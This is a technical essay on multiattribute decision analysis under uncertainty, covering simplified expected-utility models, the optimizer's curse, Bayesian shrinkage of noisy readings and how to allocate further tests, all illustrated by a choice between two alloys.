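Correlations between attributes don't affect expected utility when the utility function is additive, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. With a multiplicative function, the analyst has to account for them, which makes the full calculation laborious. For six attributes with five possible levels each, the analyst must specify 15,624 probabilities for every alternative, compared with 27 numbers for an approximation that uses only means, variances and covariances.

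Corner and Kirkwood compared such an approximation with exact calculations in *The Magnitude of Errors in Proximal Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (1996), using a variety of situations typical of decision analysis practice. It was accurate in situations that represent many applications, but they advise caution because it can be inaccurate in others.

For the alloys, correlation between the errors would matter only if it were quite different for P and Q. If the original errors of 0.10 and 0.05 have a correlation of 0.5 for P, as with porous test parts, and −0.5 for Q, as with an uneven heat treatment, the variances of the overall values are 0.0044 for P and 0.0019 for Q. Even so, Q overtakes P only if $\gamma$ is above 8.

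### How much the simple model loses

Kirkwood's test applies to one decision at a time. Researchers have tested the simple model more generally by generating large numbers of artificial decisions and comparing the alternative the model ranks first with the one that has the highest expected utility.

Theodor Stewart's *Simplified approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty* (1995) focused on how to combine the attributes. In his simulations, simply adding the single-attribute utilities changed the order of preference very little compared with the imprecision in people's answers. By far the most important step was making sure the single-attribute utilities represented the person's preferences between gambles. The earlier example, in which a product term put Q ahead of P, is consistent with this because the two alloys were nearly tied, and choosing the wrong one would have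 meant a loss of 0.014.

Analysts may be able to get usable functions without asking about gambles, which makes Stewart's finding less discouraging. Durbach cites an experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues in which utility functions from gambles matched value functions from questions about strength of preference, once the researchers corrected for the way people distort probabilities. Other studies have found that the two differ, so an analyst who relies on value functions is taking some risk.

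Durbach and Stewart (2009), in *Using expected values to simplify decision making under uncertainty*, tested the simple model. It generally performed acceptably and was fairly robust to different shapes of distribution, errors in the expected values, and changes in the number of alternatives and attributes. But some versions were very sensitive to the shape of the preference functions, especially when these were extremely nonlinear.

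Durbach's thesis describes a larger simulation, in which each decision had 9 or 29 alternatives and 10 or 20 attributes. For each attribute of each alternative, the program drew 400 levels from a mixture of ten normal distributions, one for each possible future. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile averaged 0.42 or 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the condition. That is more uncertainty than the engineer has about strength, where the same range is 0.33.

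The utility functions got steeper up to a reference level and flattened out above it. By moving the reference level and changing the utility there, Durbach could make them mostly convex, mostly concave or nearly straight. The benchmark was the alternative with the highest expected utility under an additive function. He measured the *utility loss* of each simpler model,

$$\frac{U_{\text{best}} - U_{\text{chosen}}}{U_{\text{best}} - U_{\text{worst}}},$$

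which is 0 if the model picks the best alternative and 1 if it picks the worst. Choosing at random gives about 0.50.

One model that Durbach compared with the means used *quantiles*. The 5% quantile of an attribute is the level it has a 5% chance of falling below, and the 50% quantile is the median. The model calculates the utility at three or five such points and averages the results. Durbach also added error to each model's inputs by multiplying every number by a random factor, which made it up to 10%, 20% or 30% too high or too low. The losses below come from decisions in which he had adjusted the alternatives so that none was worse than another on every attribute.

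| Largest error in the inputs | Means | Three quantiles | Five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.072 | 0.051 | 0.028 |
| 20% | 0.141 | 0.104 | 0.071 |
| 30% | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.106 |

When the inputs are correct, using average attribute magnitudes loses very little utility. The best and worst alternatives had average utilities of 0.43 and 0.33, so a loss of 0.020 of the range between them is about 0.002 on the full utility scale.

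The simple models still often missed the best alternative, but the one they chose instead was nearly as good. On average, their choice ranked between 2.0 and 2.4 in the true order, depending on the shape of the utility functions.

Errors in the inputs cause a much larger loss than ignoring the spread does. The engineer's errors are between 8% and 16% of the readings, about the same as a typical error in the 20% row. In that row, the loss from using means is seven times as large as with correct inputs. The first conclusion in Durbach and Stewart's *A comparison of simplified value function approaches for treating uncertainty* (2012) is that avoiding errors in the inputs matters more than which simple model the analyst uses, although a few quantiles give the best results.

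The shape of the utility functions affected the losses most, while the number of alternatives and attributes made almost no difference. Averaged over all levels of input error, the loss from using means was 0.07 when the functions were mostly concave and 0.13 when they were mostly convex. Durbach's explanation is that most of the levels lay in the middle and upper part of the scale, where a convex function is steep, so a small error in a level produces a large error in its utility.

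Durbach and Calder (2016), in *Modelling uncertainty in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, made the task harder in two ways. Their simulated decision-makers gave only partial information about their trade-offs, and the benchmark was a multiplicative utility function that used complete information. The analysis used SMAA, which draws the unknown weights at random. Its rankings were still fairly accurate, and were most accurate when uncertainty was described with quantiles or full probability distributions.

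### Why adding the variance can make things worse

One would expect means plus variances to beat means alone, since the second model leaves out information that the first one uses. By Durbach's account, an earlier simulation found the opposite on average, and the variance term did worst when preferences were strongly nonlinear. In his own simulation the two models were about equally good. With Kirkwood's correction the loss was 0.08 for mostly concave functions and 0.12 for mostly convex ones, against 0.07 and 0.13 without it. (The thesis prints the correction with opposite signs in two places, but the description of the simulation has the right one.)

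An example shows what goes wrong. Take a utility function of the kind Durbach simulated:

$$u(x) = \begin{cases} 0.3\,\dfrac{e^{5x} - 1}{e^{3.5} - 1} & \text{if } x \le 0.7,\\[2ex] 0.3 + 0.7\,\dfrac{1 - e^{-5(x - 0.7)}}{1 - e^{-1.5}} & \text{if } x > 0.7. \end{cases}$$

At 0.7 the slope jumps from about 1.5 to 4.5, as it might for a part that is little use until it reaches a certain strength. Suppose two alloys are compared on this attribute alone. The beliefs about them are normal, with means of 0.75 and 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15 each.

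| Method | Mean of 0.75 | Mean of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Full expected utility | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Utility of the mean | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Mean and variance | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Three quantiles | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The first alloy is much better, but the variance correction makes the two look equal. Although the correction improves the estimate for the second alloy, it makes the estimate for the first much worse. The function bends sharply downwards at 0.75, and the correction assumes that it keeps bending at that rate in both directions. Such a curve would give a utility of −0.93 at a level of 0.50, but the real utility there is 0.10 because the function flattens out below 0.7.

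The quantile model avoids this by evaluating the function at three points instead of estimating its shape from one. The table uses Keefer and Bodily's weights, which are 0.63 for the median and 0.185 each for the 5% and 95% quantiles. When Durbach used a program to search for the best weights, they were nearly the same on average (0.65, 0.16 and 0.19), and the loss with correct inputs fell below 0.001. Replacing the 5% and 95% quantiles with the lowest and highest possible levels made the results much worse. *Certainty Equivalents for Three-Point Discrete-Distribution Approximations* also found several three-point methods quite accurate, provided that risk aversion and the shape of the distributions stay within reasonable bounds.

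Durbach ranks the variance model last among the simple ones, partly because people find variances hard to judge. That matters little for measurement error, since the engineer can take the variance from calibration data, but the problem with curvature remains.

### What the simulations take for granted

Some of the choices Durbach made in his simulations favour the simple model. He drew the spread of every attribute from the same range for every alternative, so over ten or twenty attributes the corrections for uncertainty are about the same size for all the alternatives and largely cancel. The simulations would seldom include a choice between a well-tested alloy and a barely tested one, which is where Kirkwood's test found a reversal. They also didn't include any decision with as few as two attributes, where a single badly curved function has much more influence.

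Durbach added errors only to the simple models' inputs, while the expected-utility benchmark always used the correct distributions. An engineer who calculated expected utility from the same poor readings would also lose a good deal. The large losses from faulty inputs in the table are therefore a good reason to get better readings, but not a reason to prefer the full calculation when the readings are poor.

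Five quantiles also look more robust in the simulation than they would be for the engineer. Each simulated quantile had its own independent error, so averaging five of them cancelled part of the error. If the engineer derives all five from one strength reading that is 0.08 too high, they all share that error and none of it cancels. The remaining advantage comes only from following the curve, 0.004 against 0.020.

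Durbach studied uncertainty about future events, not about fixed magnitudes. This difference hardly matters for calculating expected utility, because the engineer averages over both kinds of uncertainty in the same way.

He acknowledges the method's limits and expects that someone could construct counterexamples to his findings. Real decisions would be a better test, but it is hard to see how anyone could run it. People form their preferences partly during an analysis, so there is no settled right answer to check the result against. A fair comparison of several models would also require the same person to work through the same decision several times, each time as if it were new.

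## Why the winner is overrated and how to correct for it

The errors in the engineer's readings have mean zero, so before the tests there was no reason to expect P's plug-in value to be too high rather than too low. But errors that raise an alloy's plug-in value also help it rank first, so the top-ranked alloy has probably had luckier readings than the others.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average. This is true even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many repetitions. (Smith is the James Smith who argued with Dyer about strength of preference.)

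One of their examples has two alternatives with the same true value. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by, say, 0.05. If the errors are independent, the four combinations of high and low are equally likely. In three of them at least one estimate is high, and the decision-maker picks an alternative that looks 0.05 better than it is. The chosen alternative looks 0.05 worse than it is only when both estimates are low. The average overstatement is 0.025, although neither estimate is biased.

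Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short general proof. Let $c$ be the alternative with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The first step holds because no alternative has a higher true value than $b$, and the second because no alternative has a higher estimate than $c$. The last term is the error of one particular alternative, which averages zero. The overstatement on the left therefore averages zero or more.

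Its size depends on how many alternatives compete. For equally good alternatives with independent normal errors, Smith and Winkler's figures include these:

| Number of alternatives | Average overstatement, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Herrmann and Mehta's example has 576 radiation detection designs. With that many alternatives, the overstatement would be about 3.1 standard deviations. For two equally good alloys, it would be 0.56 × 0.056, or about 0.03, which is three times P's lead.

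The overstatement is largest when the alternatives have equal true values. When the true values differ, the best alternative often wins because it is better, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives whose true values were a distance Δ apart, and later corrected their published figures for the overstatement in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Distances and overstatements are again in standard deviations of the error.

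| Distance Δ | Overstatement as first published | Corrected overstatement | Probability of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The curse is thus more persistent than the 2006 paper suggested. At a distance of 1, the decision-maker picks the best alternative nearly three-quarters of the time but still overrates the choice by half a standard deviation.

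The correction note attributes the withdrawn figures to an unspecified error in the simulation. The figures closely match the highest estimate minus the true value of the *best* alternative, rather than of the chosen one. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate these two measures and show that they differ by the opportunity cost of the choice. At a distance of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the best alternative's true value by 0.22 on average, and the chosen alternative falls short of the best by 0.32, so the highest estimate exceeds the chosen alternative's true value by 0.54.

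Positively correlated errors weaken the curse. In the example with two alternatives, if the estimates are always both high or both low, the choice favours neither kind of error and the overstatement averages zero. More generally, if all the errors have the same correlation $r$ and the true values are equal, the overstatement shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r}$. With the partly shared calibration error in the strength machine, for instance, it would fall from 0.03 to 0.02. (The offset itself still makes both alloys look better or worse than they are, but the selection doesn't add to it.)

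Auctions have a related problem, the *winner's curse*. If bidders estimate the value of the same oil field, the one who overestimates it most tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, in which the winning bid averaged \$10.01. Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less than their estimates. Similarly, a decision-maker choosing between alloys can lower the estimates themselves.

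### Shrinking a reading

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule. Suppose that the magnitudes of an attribute among comparable alternatives are normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that the error in a reading $x$ is normal with standard deviation $s$. The probability density of a magnitude $\mu$, given the reading, is then proportional to

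$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu - m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The two factors are the prior and the error probability, as in Herrmann and Mehta's update rule. Multiplying them adds the exponents, and completing the square in $\mu$ gives another normal distribution, with mean

$$\frac{m/\tau^2 + x/s^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/s^2} = m + \rho\,(x - m), \qquad \rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2},$$

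and variance $(1-\rho)\tau^2$. The factor $\rho$ is the reliability of the attribute. The best estimate keeps that share of the reading's distance from the average and gives up the rest, which is *shrinkage*.

Shrinkage removes the curse because it holds the readings fixed and averages over the true values that might have produced them, as the engineer's correction for curvature does. The engineer picks an alloy from the readings, so the estimate already accounts for which alloy won. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a study of randomized product tests at Amazon, makes the same argument about launching only the features that pass a threshold.

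This guarantee requires the right prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those with statistically significant results. Among these, the raw estimates were too high on average, while the shrunk estimates were unbiased whatever the significance threshold. But the shrinkage used the same prior that had generated the effects, and a real analyst can't count on having that prior.

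### Q overtakes P

With the reliabilities already calculated, a strength reading keeps 69% of its distance from the average of 0.5, and an elongation reading keeps 90%.

| | P: reading | P: shrunk | Q: reading | Q: shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.90 | 0.777 | 0.62 | 0.583 |
| Elongation | 0.40 | 0.410 | 0.66 | 0.644 |
| Overall value | 0.650 | 0.593 | 0.640 | 0.614 |

Q is now ahead by 0.020. P loses more than Q because its score depended on one very high reading of the attribute the engineer measures less precisely. The value function is still an equally weighted sum of linear terms, and the result doesn't require the engineer to be risk-averse.

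The remaining uncertainty is large. After shrinkage, the variance is 0.0069 for each alloy's strength and 0.00225 for its elongation, so the difference between the overall values has a standard deviation of 0.068. The probability that Q is truly better is $\Phi(0.020/0.068)$, or about 0.62, compared with 0.45 without the prior.

An analyst might try to save work by shrinking only the two totals. The reliability of the overall value is 0.78, which gives

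$$P:\; 0.5 + 0.78 \times 0.15 = 0.617, \qquad Q:\; 0.5 + 0.78 \times 0.14 = 0.610.$$

P stays ahead, as it must. Moving two numbers towards the same average by the same proportion cannot change their order.

Both calculations are correct, but they average over different groups of alloys. The true values average 0.617 among all alloys with a plug-in value of 0.65, but only 0.593 among those with P's two readings. The larger group includes some alloys that got their 0.65 mainly from elongation, which the engineer can trust, and others that got it mainly from strength. Adding the readings before shrinking them discards what the engineer knows about how much each attribute contributed.

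If the engineer chose repeatedly from ten random alloys of this kind, picking the highest plug-in value would give an average true value of 0.6444. Shrinking each attribute first would raise it to 0.6456, which is hardly worth the effort. With a strength error of 0.20 instead of 0.10, the averages would be 0.617 and 0.630. Attribute-level shrinkage is therefore worthwhile when the attributes differ a lot in reliability. Otherwise it mainly matters when the top alternatives are nearly tied, as they are here.

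The change is larger still when one alternative was measured less accurately than another. In the example where a cheaper machine tested P's strength, with an error of 0.20, only an engineer with a risk aversion above 2.7 preferred Q. With the prior, the estimate of P's strength is only 36% as far from the average as the reading was, and P's overall value drops to 0.527. Q then wins by almost 0.09 even for an engineer who doesn't mind risk.

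For a curved value function, the engineer should shrink the readings first and then allow for curvature. Under the geometric mean, Q's lead grows from 0.040 to about 0.05. Under the quadratic mean, which favours uneven alloys, P still leads, but by less than 0.01 instead of 0.056.

### When the curse affects only the forecast

Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse need not lead to bad decisions. In the problem he describes, a person faces one of several situations, each with its own choice between two options. Picking the option with the higher estimate is sensible in each situation, but averaging the winning estimates overstates the value of the whole plan.

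Suppose the engineer chooses between two random alloys for each of twenty parts. Each winner's plug-in value is too high by about 0.015 on average, so the total is too high by about 0.3. Adding more parts doesn't cancel these errors, because each one is upward on average. If the engineer uses the total to decide whether redesigning the motor is worth the cost, the curse can still lead to a bad decision about the redesign.

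Gelman had addressed this problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in a 2007 paper, written independently of Smith and Winkler. They offered two remedies, a hierarchical Bayesian model and the *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates new data from a model fitted to the original data to see how far the usual method overstates the result. Gelman now considers Smith and Winkler's paper the better of the two, partly because it made a stronger case that the problem matters. He also notes that Smith and Winkler allowed for options with different levels of uncertainty.

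That difference matters because unequal uncertainty is what makes picking the top estimate the wrong choice. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. With an error of 50 for every programme, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but picking it was still the best policy.

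In a second simulation, titotal gave half the programmes an error of 200. These speculative programmes were no better on average than the others, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time. When the top programmes of each type were compared by their raw estimates, the worse one was chosen about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative half saved nearly twice as many lives as relying on the raw estimates. Shrinkage, which multiplied the well-evidenced estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, did better than either policy. The choice between the two types was then right about 75% of the time.

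*Decision System Engineering* describes the same effect in admissions. A fixed bar on raw scores lets in too many people from the group with noisier scores, and an evaluator who applies Bayes' rule reverses this. This remedy is uncomfortable when the alternatives are people rather than, say, alloys, because an individual then needs a higher score for belonging to a group that the test measures badly.

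### Estimating the prior from the alternatives

The engineer knows from experience how alloys of this kind vary. Someone without that experience can try to learn it from the alternatives themselves. If the errors are independent of the magnitudes, the variance of the readings across alternatives is $\tau^2 + s^2$, so subtracting the known error variance $s^2$ leaves an estimate of $\tau^2$. For example, if the strength readings of twelve alloys have a variance of 0.0325 and the error variance is 0.01, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is 0.0225.

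Twelve alloys give only a rough estimate of that variance. Its standard error is about 0.014, so the reliability of strength ranges from 0.46 to 0.78 within one standard error of the estimate. With only two alloys, the estimate is nearly useless. It can even be negative, in which case analysts usually set it to zero, which replaces every reading with the average.

A *hierarchical model* handles this better by treating $m$ and $\tau$ as uncertain too, with their own prior distributions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that in Smith and Winkler's version, each estimate moves towards a mixture of the prior mean and the average of all the estimates. The average gets more weight when there are more alternatives. Some bias remains if the assumed distributions are wrong.

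A shortlist is a poor sample for estimating the average to shrink towards. If the engineer picked twelve alloys out of a hundred because of their high readings, the average of those twelve readings is too high and shrinking towards it corrects too little, so the calculation should use all hundred.

The choice also depends on which alloys count as comparable. Suppose P belongs to a family of high-strength alloys whose average strength is 0.8 instead of 0.5, with the same spread. Its reading of 0.90 then shrinks only to 0.869, P's overall value is 0.640, and P wins. With that spread, P wins whenever its family's average strength exceeds about 0.63. No formula picks the right family, and doing so seems to require knowledge of metallurgy more than statistics.

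### Correlated attributes

Shrinking each attribute's estimate separately, as above, is right when strength and elongation are uncorrelated among comparable alloys and their errors are independent. When the attributes or their errors are related, a reading of one attribute also helps estimate the other.

Plant and animal breeders have long dealt with this problem. They want to select the plants with the best genes, but they can observe only traits such as height and yield, which also depend on soil and weather. The share of a trait's variance that comes from genetic differences is its *heritability*, which *Estimating optimum and base selection indices in plant and animal breeding programs* calculates in the same way as reliability. To combine traits, breeders use an index that Smith and Hazel developed in 1936 and 1943. *Integrating multivariate selection indices with weighted rank aggregation*,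 a study of drought-tolerant poplars, gives its coefficients, which in the notation of the alloys are

$$b = C_x^{-1} C_\mu\, w.$$

Here $w$ is the list of value weights, $C_\mu$ is the covariance matrix of the true magnitudes and $C_x$ is that of the readings. *Genomic Selection for Optimum Index with Dry Biomass Yield*, which applies such indices to sorghum, explains that these coefficients give the index the highest possible correlation with true merit. For uncorrelated attributes, each $b_j$ is just the weight times the reliability, 0.35 for strength and 0.45 for elongation. Correlation changes the alloys' values as follows:

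| Correlation between true strength and elongation | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.583 | 0.593 |
| 0 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.624 |

If strong alloys also tend to stretch well, P's poor elongation is evidence that its strength reading was too high, and its estimated strength drops from 0.777 to 0.738. Q is above average on both attributes, so each reading supports the other. If strong alloys tend to stretch badly, Q's good readings on both are a little less credible, and its lead halves. Q wins in all three cases.

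The index separates preferences from measurement quality. The weights $w$ still describe what the engineer wants, and the coefficients $b$ specify how to combine the available readings to pursue it. An engineer who instead lowered the weight of strength because the test is poor would get a similar ranking here, but would have to choose new weights whenever the test changed.

### Readings too good to be true

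With normal distributions, shrinkage moves every reading toward the average by the same proportion of its distance from it, so a higher reading always gives a higher estimate. Real errors often have *heavier tails*, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. For example, nobody would treat Possolo's reading of 212 volts at a wall outlet as evidence that the voltage was slightly raised.

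Suppose that 5% of strength tests go wrong in some way the engineer can't see, and that the error in those tests has a standard deviation of 0.50 instead of 0.10. A very high reading is then more likely to come from a bad test than from a superb alloy. Alternatively, suppose the tests are all sound but 5% of alloys come from an unusual group whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 0.50. The expected strengths are:

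| Strength reading | Everything normal | 5% bad tests | 5% unusual alloys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.27 |

When tests are occasionally bad, the estimate rises until the reading reaches about 0.95 and then falls, so an alloy that reads 1.10 gets a lower estimate than one that reads 0.90. When alloys are occasionally unusual, the engineer should accept an extreme reading almost unchanged. Ordinary readings look nearly the same in all three columns, so they are little help in deciding which column applies.

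P's strength reading of 0.90 is just high enough for this to matter. Bad tests would widen Q's lead from 0.020 to 0.036, while unusual alloys would narrow it from 0.020 to 0.013.

*A normative theory of luck* discusses a similar reversal in judging people and firms. In a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu, success makes further success more likely, and this effect is stronger in some settings than in others. The most extreme successes tend to come from the settings where early luck matters most, so the top performers can have less merit than those just below them.

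Statisticians who worry about shrinking a real breakthrough too much can let the amount of shrinkage vary. The 2025 version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* gives each experiment its own factor for the spread of the prior, so that a surprisingly large effect can be shrunk much less. This amounts to assuming the last column of the table, which is reasonable for product tests with thousands of customers, where a few ideas may really be exceptional and the errors are well understood. For a single strength test on a single part, the column with bad tests seems at least as plausible.

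### The objection that nobody knows the prior

After presenting Smith and Winkler's solution, Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Chris Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, raises the same problem for charities in *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019). He argues that the data needed for a prior often don't exist and that several priors may look equally defensible. He would instead favour options that look good under several models. titotal recommends shrinkage in principle but agrees that it is hard in practice, because nobody observes the true spread of effects or of errors, and a badly chosen correction could make matters worse.

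One reply is that taking readings at face value, as in the earlier Monte Carlo draws, doesn't avoid the choice of a prior. It gives the same answers as a prior in which a strength of 50 is as plausible as one of 0.5. The engineer certainly doesn't believe that, and even a rough prior is closer to the truth.

It also helps to check how much the answer depends on the prior. If both alloys belong to the same family, the average $m$ cancels when the engineer compares them, so only the spread matters:

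| Standard deviation of magnitudes, both attributes | P | Q | Probability that Q is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.560 | 0.594 | 0.72 |
| 0.15 | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.62 |
| 0.20 | 0.613 | 0.623 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.45 |

P overtakes Q only when the standard deviation reaches about 0.31. Magnitudes spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29, so the engineer can be very unsure of the spread and still prefer Q. The argument for Q is weaker if the two attributes vary by different amounts. With the standard deviation of strength kept at 0.15, P wins if that of elongation is below about 0.09. Someone defending P could therefore argue that elongation varies this little or dispute the choice of family.

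Ben-Haim's own alternative, the *info-gap* method, needs no prior. It calculates how large the errors could be before each option fails to meet a minimum requirement, and chooses the option that tolerates the largest errors. If the motor part needs an overall value of 0.50, P meets it even if both its readings are too high by 2.0 standard deviations, while Q meets it only up to 1.9. The method chooses P for any requirement below P's plug-in value, because the two alloys have the same error sizes. It would penalize P for a worse test, but it can't use the fact that a strength of 0.90 is rare, so it is more attractive for a novel decision than for this one.

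In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell replied to critics that it already mostly deals with the optimizer's curse by adjusting key inputs skeptically instead of taking the data at face value, though not always consistently. For example, titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the effect found in the main deworming study by 0.13. This resembles shrinking each attribute before adding them. titotal doubts that it's enough, because GiveWell examines each programme separately and doesn't account for its own selection of the best ones. That wouldn't matter if each adjustment were the correct Bayesian one, because selection adds no bias to estimates that already condition on the evidence. The doubt is justified to the extent that GiveWell's adjustments don't grow with the uncertainty of the evidence.

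Another complaint is that shrinkage makes people too timid. Tran (2017), in *Bayesian-adjusted Estimates in Project Selection*, compared investors who fund every project with an estimate above a threshold. When fewer than half of the proposals are truly good, investors who shrink their estimates fund too few projects, and investors who use raw estimates fund too many. The first group's projects perform better on average, but the second group's include a larger share of both big wins and losses. Someone who cares especially about big wins should put that preference into the utility function and apply it to the whole distribution of beliefs. Raw estimates are a poor substitute because they favour options with large errors, even those with no chance of a big win.

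An analyst who only wants a forecast that selection hasn't inflated doesn't need a prior. In *cross-fitting*, the analyst chooses the winner using one part of the data, estimates its value from the other part, then swaps the parts and averages the results. Selection doesn't inflate the estimates because each comes from data that played no role in the choice. Berman and colleagues found in simulations of two-option experiments that cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were equal or moderately different, while the raw estimate did best when they were far apart. The raw estimates from all the data were always best for choosing which option to use. Their options had equally precise measurements and only one outcome each. With P and Q, cross-fitting could correct an inflated forecast for P, but it would not show that Q is the better choice.

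## Which attributes to measure again

Q now has a 62% probability of being the better alloy, so the engineer has good reason to run more tests before ordering. Each test costs money and measures only one property of one alloy.

The US Domestic Nuclear Detection Office faced the same problem on a much larger scale when it was choosing airport radiation detectors. It had to decide how often to test each of the 576 designs on each of the eleven materials. Testing every design once on every material would take 6,336 tests, and a single test gives little information about how reliably a detector works.

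Herrmann and Mehta call this the *sample allocation problem*. The decision-maker has a fixed number of measurements, $T$, and chooses how many of them, $N_{ij}$, to allocate to attribute $j$ of alternative $i$. All measurements cost the same. The aim is either a low expected opportunity cost or a high probability of picking the best alternative. Earlier research mostly concerned computer simulations, where one run returns all of an alternative's scores, so the researcher has to decide which alternative to run but not which attribute to measure.

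### The most accurate value for one alloy

Suppose first that the engineer wants to know one alloy's overall value as accurately as possible. Averaging $n_j$ independent readings of attribute $j$ divides its error variance by $n_j$, so with a weighted sum the error variance of the overall value is

$$\sum_j \frac{w_j^2 s_j^2}{n_j}.$$

One more test of attribute $j$ reduces this by about $w_j^2 s_j^2/n_j^2$. If that reduction is larger for one attribute than for another, the engineer should move a test to the first attribute. The best split makes the reductions equal, which requires

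$$n_j \propto w_j s_j.$$

For the alloys, $w_j s_j$ is 0.05 for strength and 0.025 for elongation, so the engineer should run two strength tests for every elongation test. With 30 tests of one alloy:

| Strength tests | Elongation tests | Error variance of the overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0.000208 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.000188 |

The two-to-one split reduces the variance by 10%. The exact ratio isn't critical, since a three-to-one split would give a variance only about 4% above the minimum. Differences in cost can matter more. To account for them, the engineer should divide each $w_j s_j$ by the square root of the cost of one test of that attribute. If strength tests cost four times as much as elongation tests, equal numbers are best.

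Survey statisticians call this rule *Neyman allocation*. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compared it with simpler rules in a simulation that divided 400 measurements among several groups. Compared with an even split, Neyman allocation lowered the variance by 9%, while allocating by weight alone raised it by 6% because it took too few measurements from the groups with the largest errors.

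Weights can still make a large difference. If three attributes have equal errors and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the rule gives a variance 38% lower than an even split. In *Sample Allocation for Multiple Attribute Selection Problems*, Leber and Herrmann (2014) simulated choices based on three attributes with normal errors. They found the best alternative more often with allocation rules that used the decision-maker's preferences and knowledge about the alternatives than with an even split. Their other 2014 study suggested rules based on the value function and the general shape of the *frontier*, the set of alternatives that no other alternative beats on every attribute. In 2015, they derived separate rules for choosing by expected value and for multinomial selection, since the best tests depend on how the decision-maker will use the results. Leber's dissertation, *Optimal Budget-Constrained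 Sample Allocation for Selection Decisions with Multiple Uncertain Attributes*, concludes that organizations should build the value function and plan the tests together. An organization that plans its tests first can't use the weights to decide what to test.

With a curved value function, slopes replace weights, so the best split of tests differs between alloys. Under the geometric mean, P has slopes of 0.33 and 0.75, so it needs slightly more elongation tests than strength tests, while Q still needs about two strength tests for each elongation test.

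### Tests that could change the choice

If every alloy must get the same tests, the $w_j s_j$ rule also works for choosing between alloys, because it minimizes the error in every difference between them. But the engineer can test some alloys more than others, and already has readings and a prior. Another test is then useful only if its result could change which alloy the engineer orders.

For example, suppose the engineer tests P's strength again. The current estimate is 0.777, and there is a 23% chance that the new reading will be above 0.875, which would put P ahead of Q. P's lead in those cases averages 0.015, so the test raises the expected value of the chosen alloy by 0.23 × 0.015, or about 0.0035.

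There is a general formula for this gain when beliefs and errors are normal. Let $\tau_j^2$ be the variance of the current belief about the attribute. The new reading will change the alloy's estimated overall value by a random amount with standard deviation

$$\tilde\sigma = \frac{w_j\,\tau_j^2}{\sqrt{\tau_j^2 + s_j^2}}.$$

If the alloy is a distance $\Delta$ from its closest competitor for first place, the expected gain is

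$$\tilde\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tilde\sigma}\right) - \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\tilde\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. The table applies it to P and Q and to two further alloys, each with an estimated overall value of 0.50. One of them has had the same tests as P and Q. The other is untested, so the engineer knows only the average for its kind.

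| Next test | Chance of changing the choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of P or Q | 23% | 0.0035 |
| Elongation of P or Q | 11% | 0.0009 |
| Strength of the tested alloy at 0.50 | under 0.01% | 0.0000 |
| Strength of the untested alloy | 3% | 0.0008 |
| Elongation of the untested alloy | 6% | 0.0017 |

Testing the strength of either P or Q is the best next step. Knowing both alloys perfectly would be worth 0.018, and one test provides about a fifth of that.

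The engineer is much less certain about the untested alloy than about P or Q, but testing it is worth less than testing either of them because it probably isn't the best. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) makes the same distinction between two ways of choosing what to ask customers. *Uncertainty sampling* means asking about whatever is most uncertain under the model, whether or not the answer could change the selection. Value-of-information methods choose the question expected to improve the decision most.

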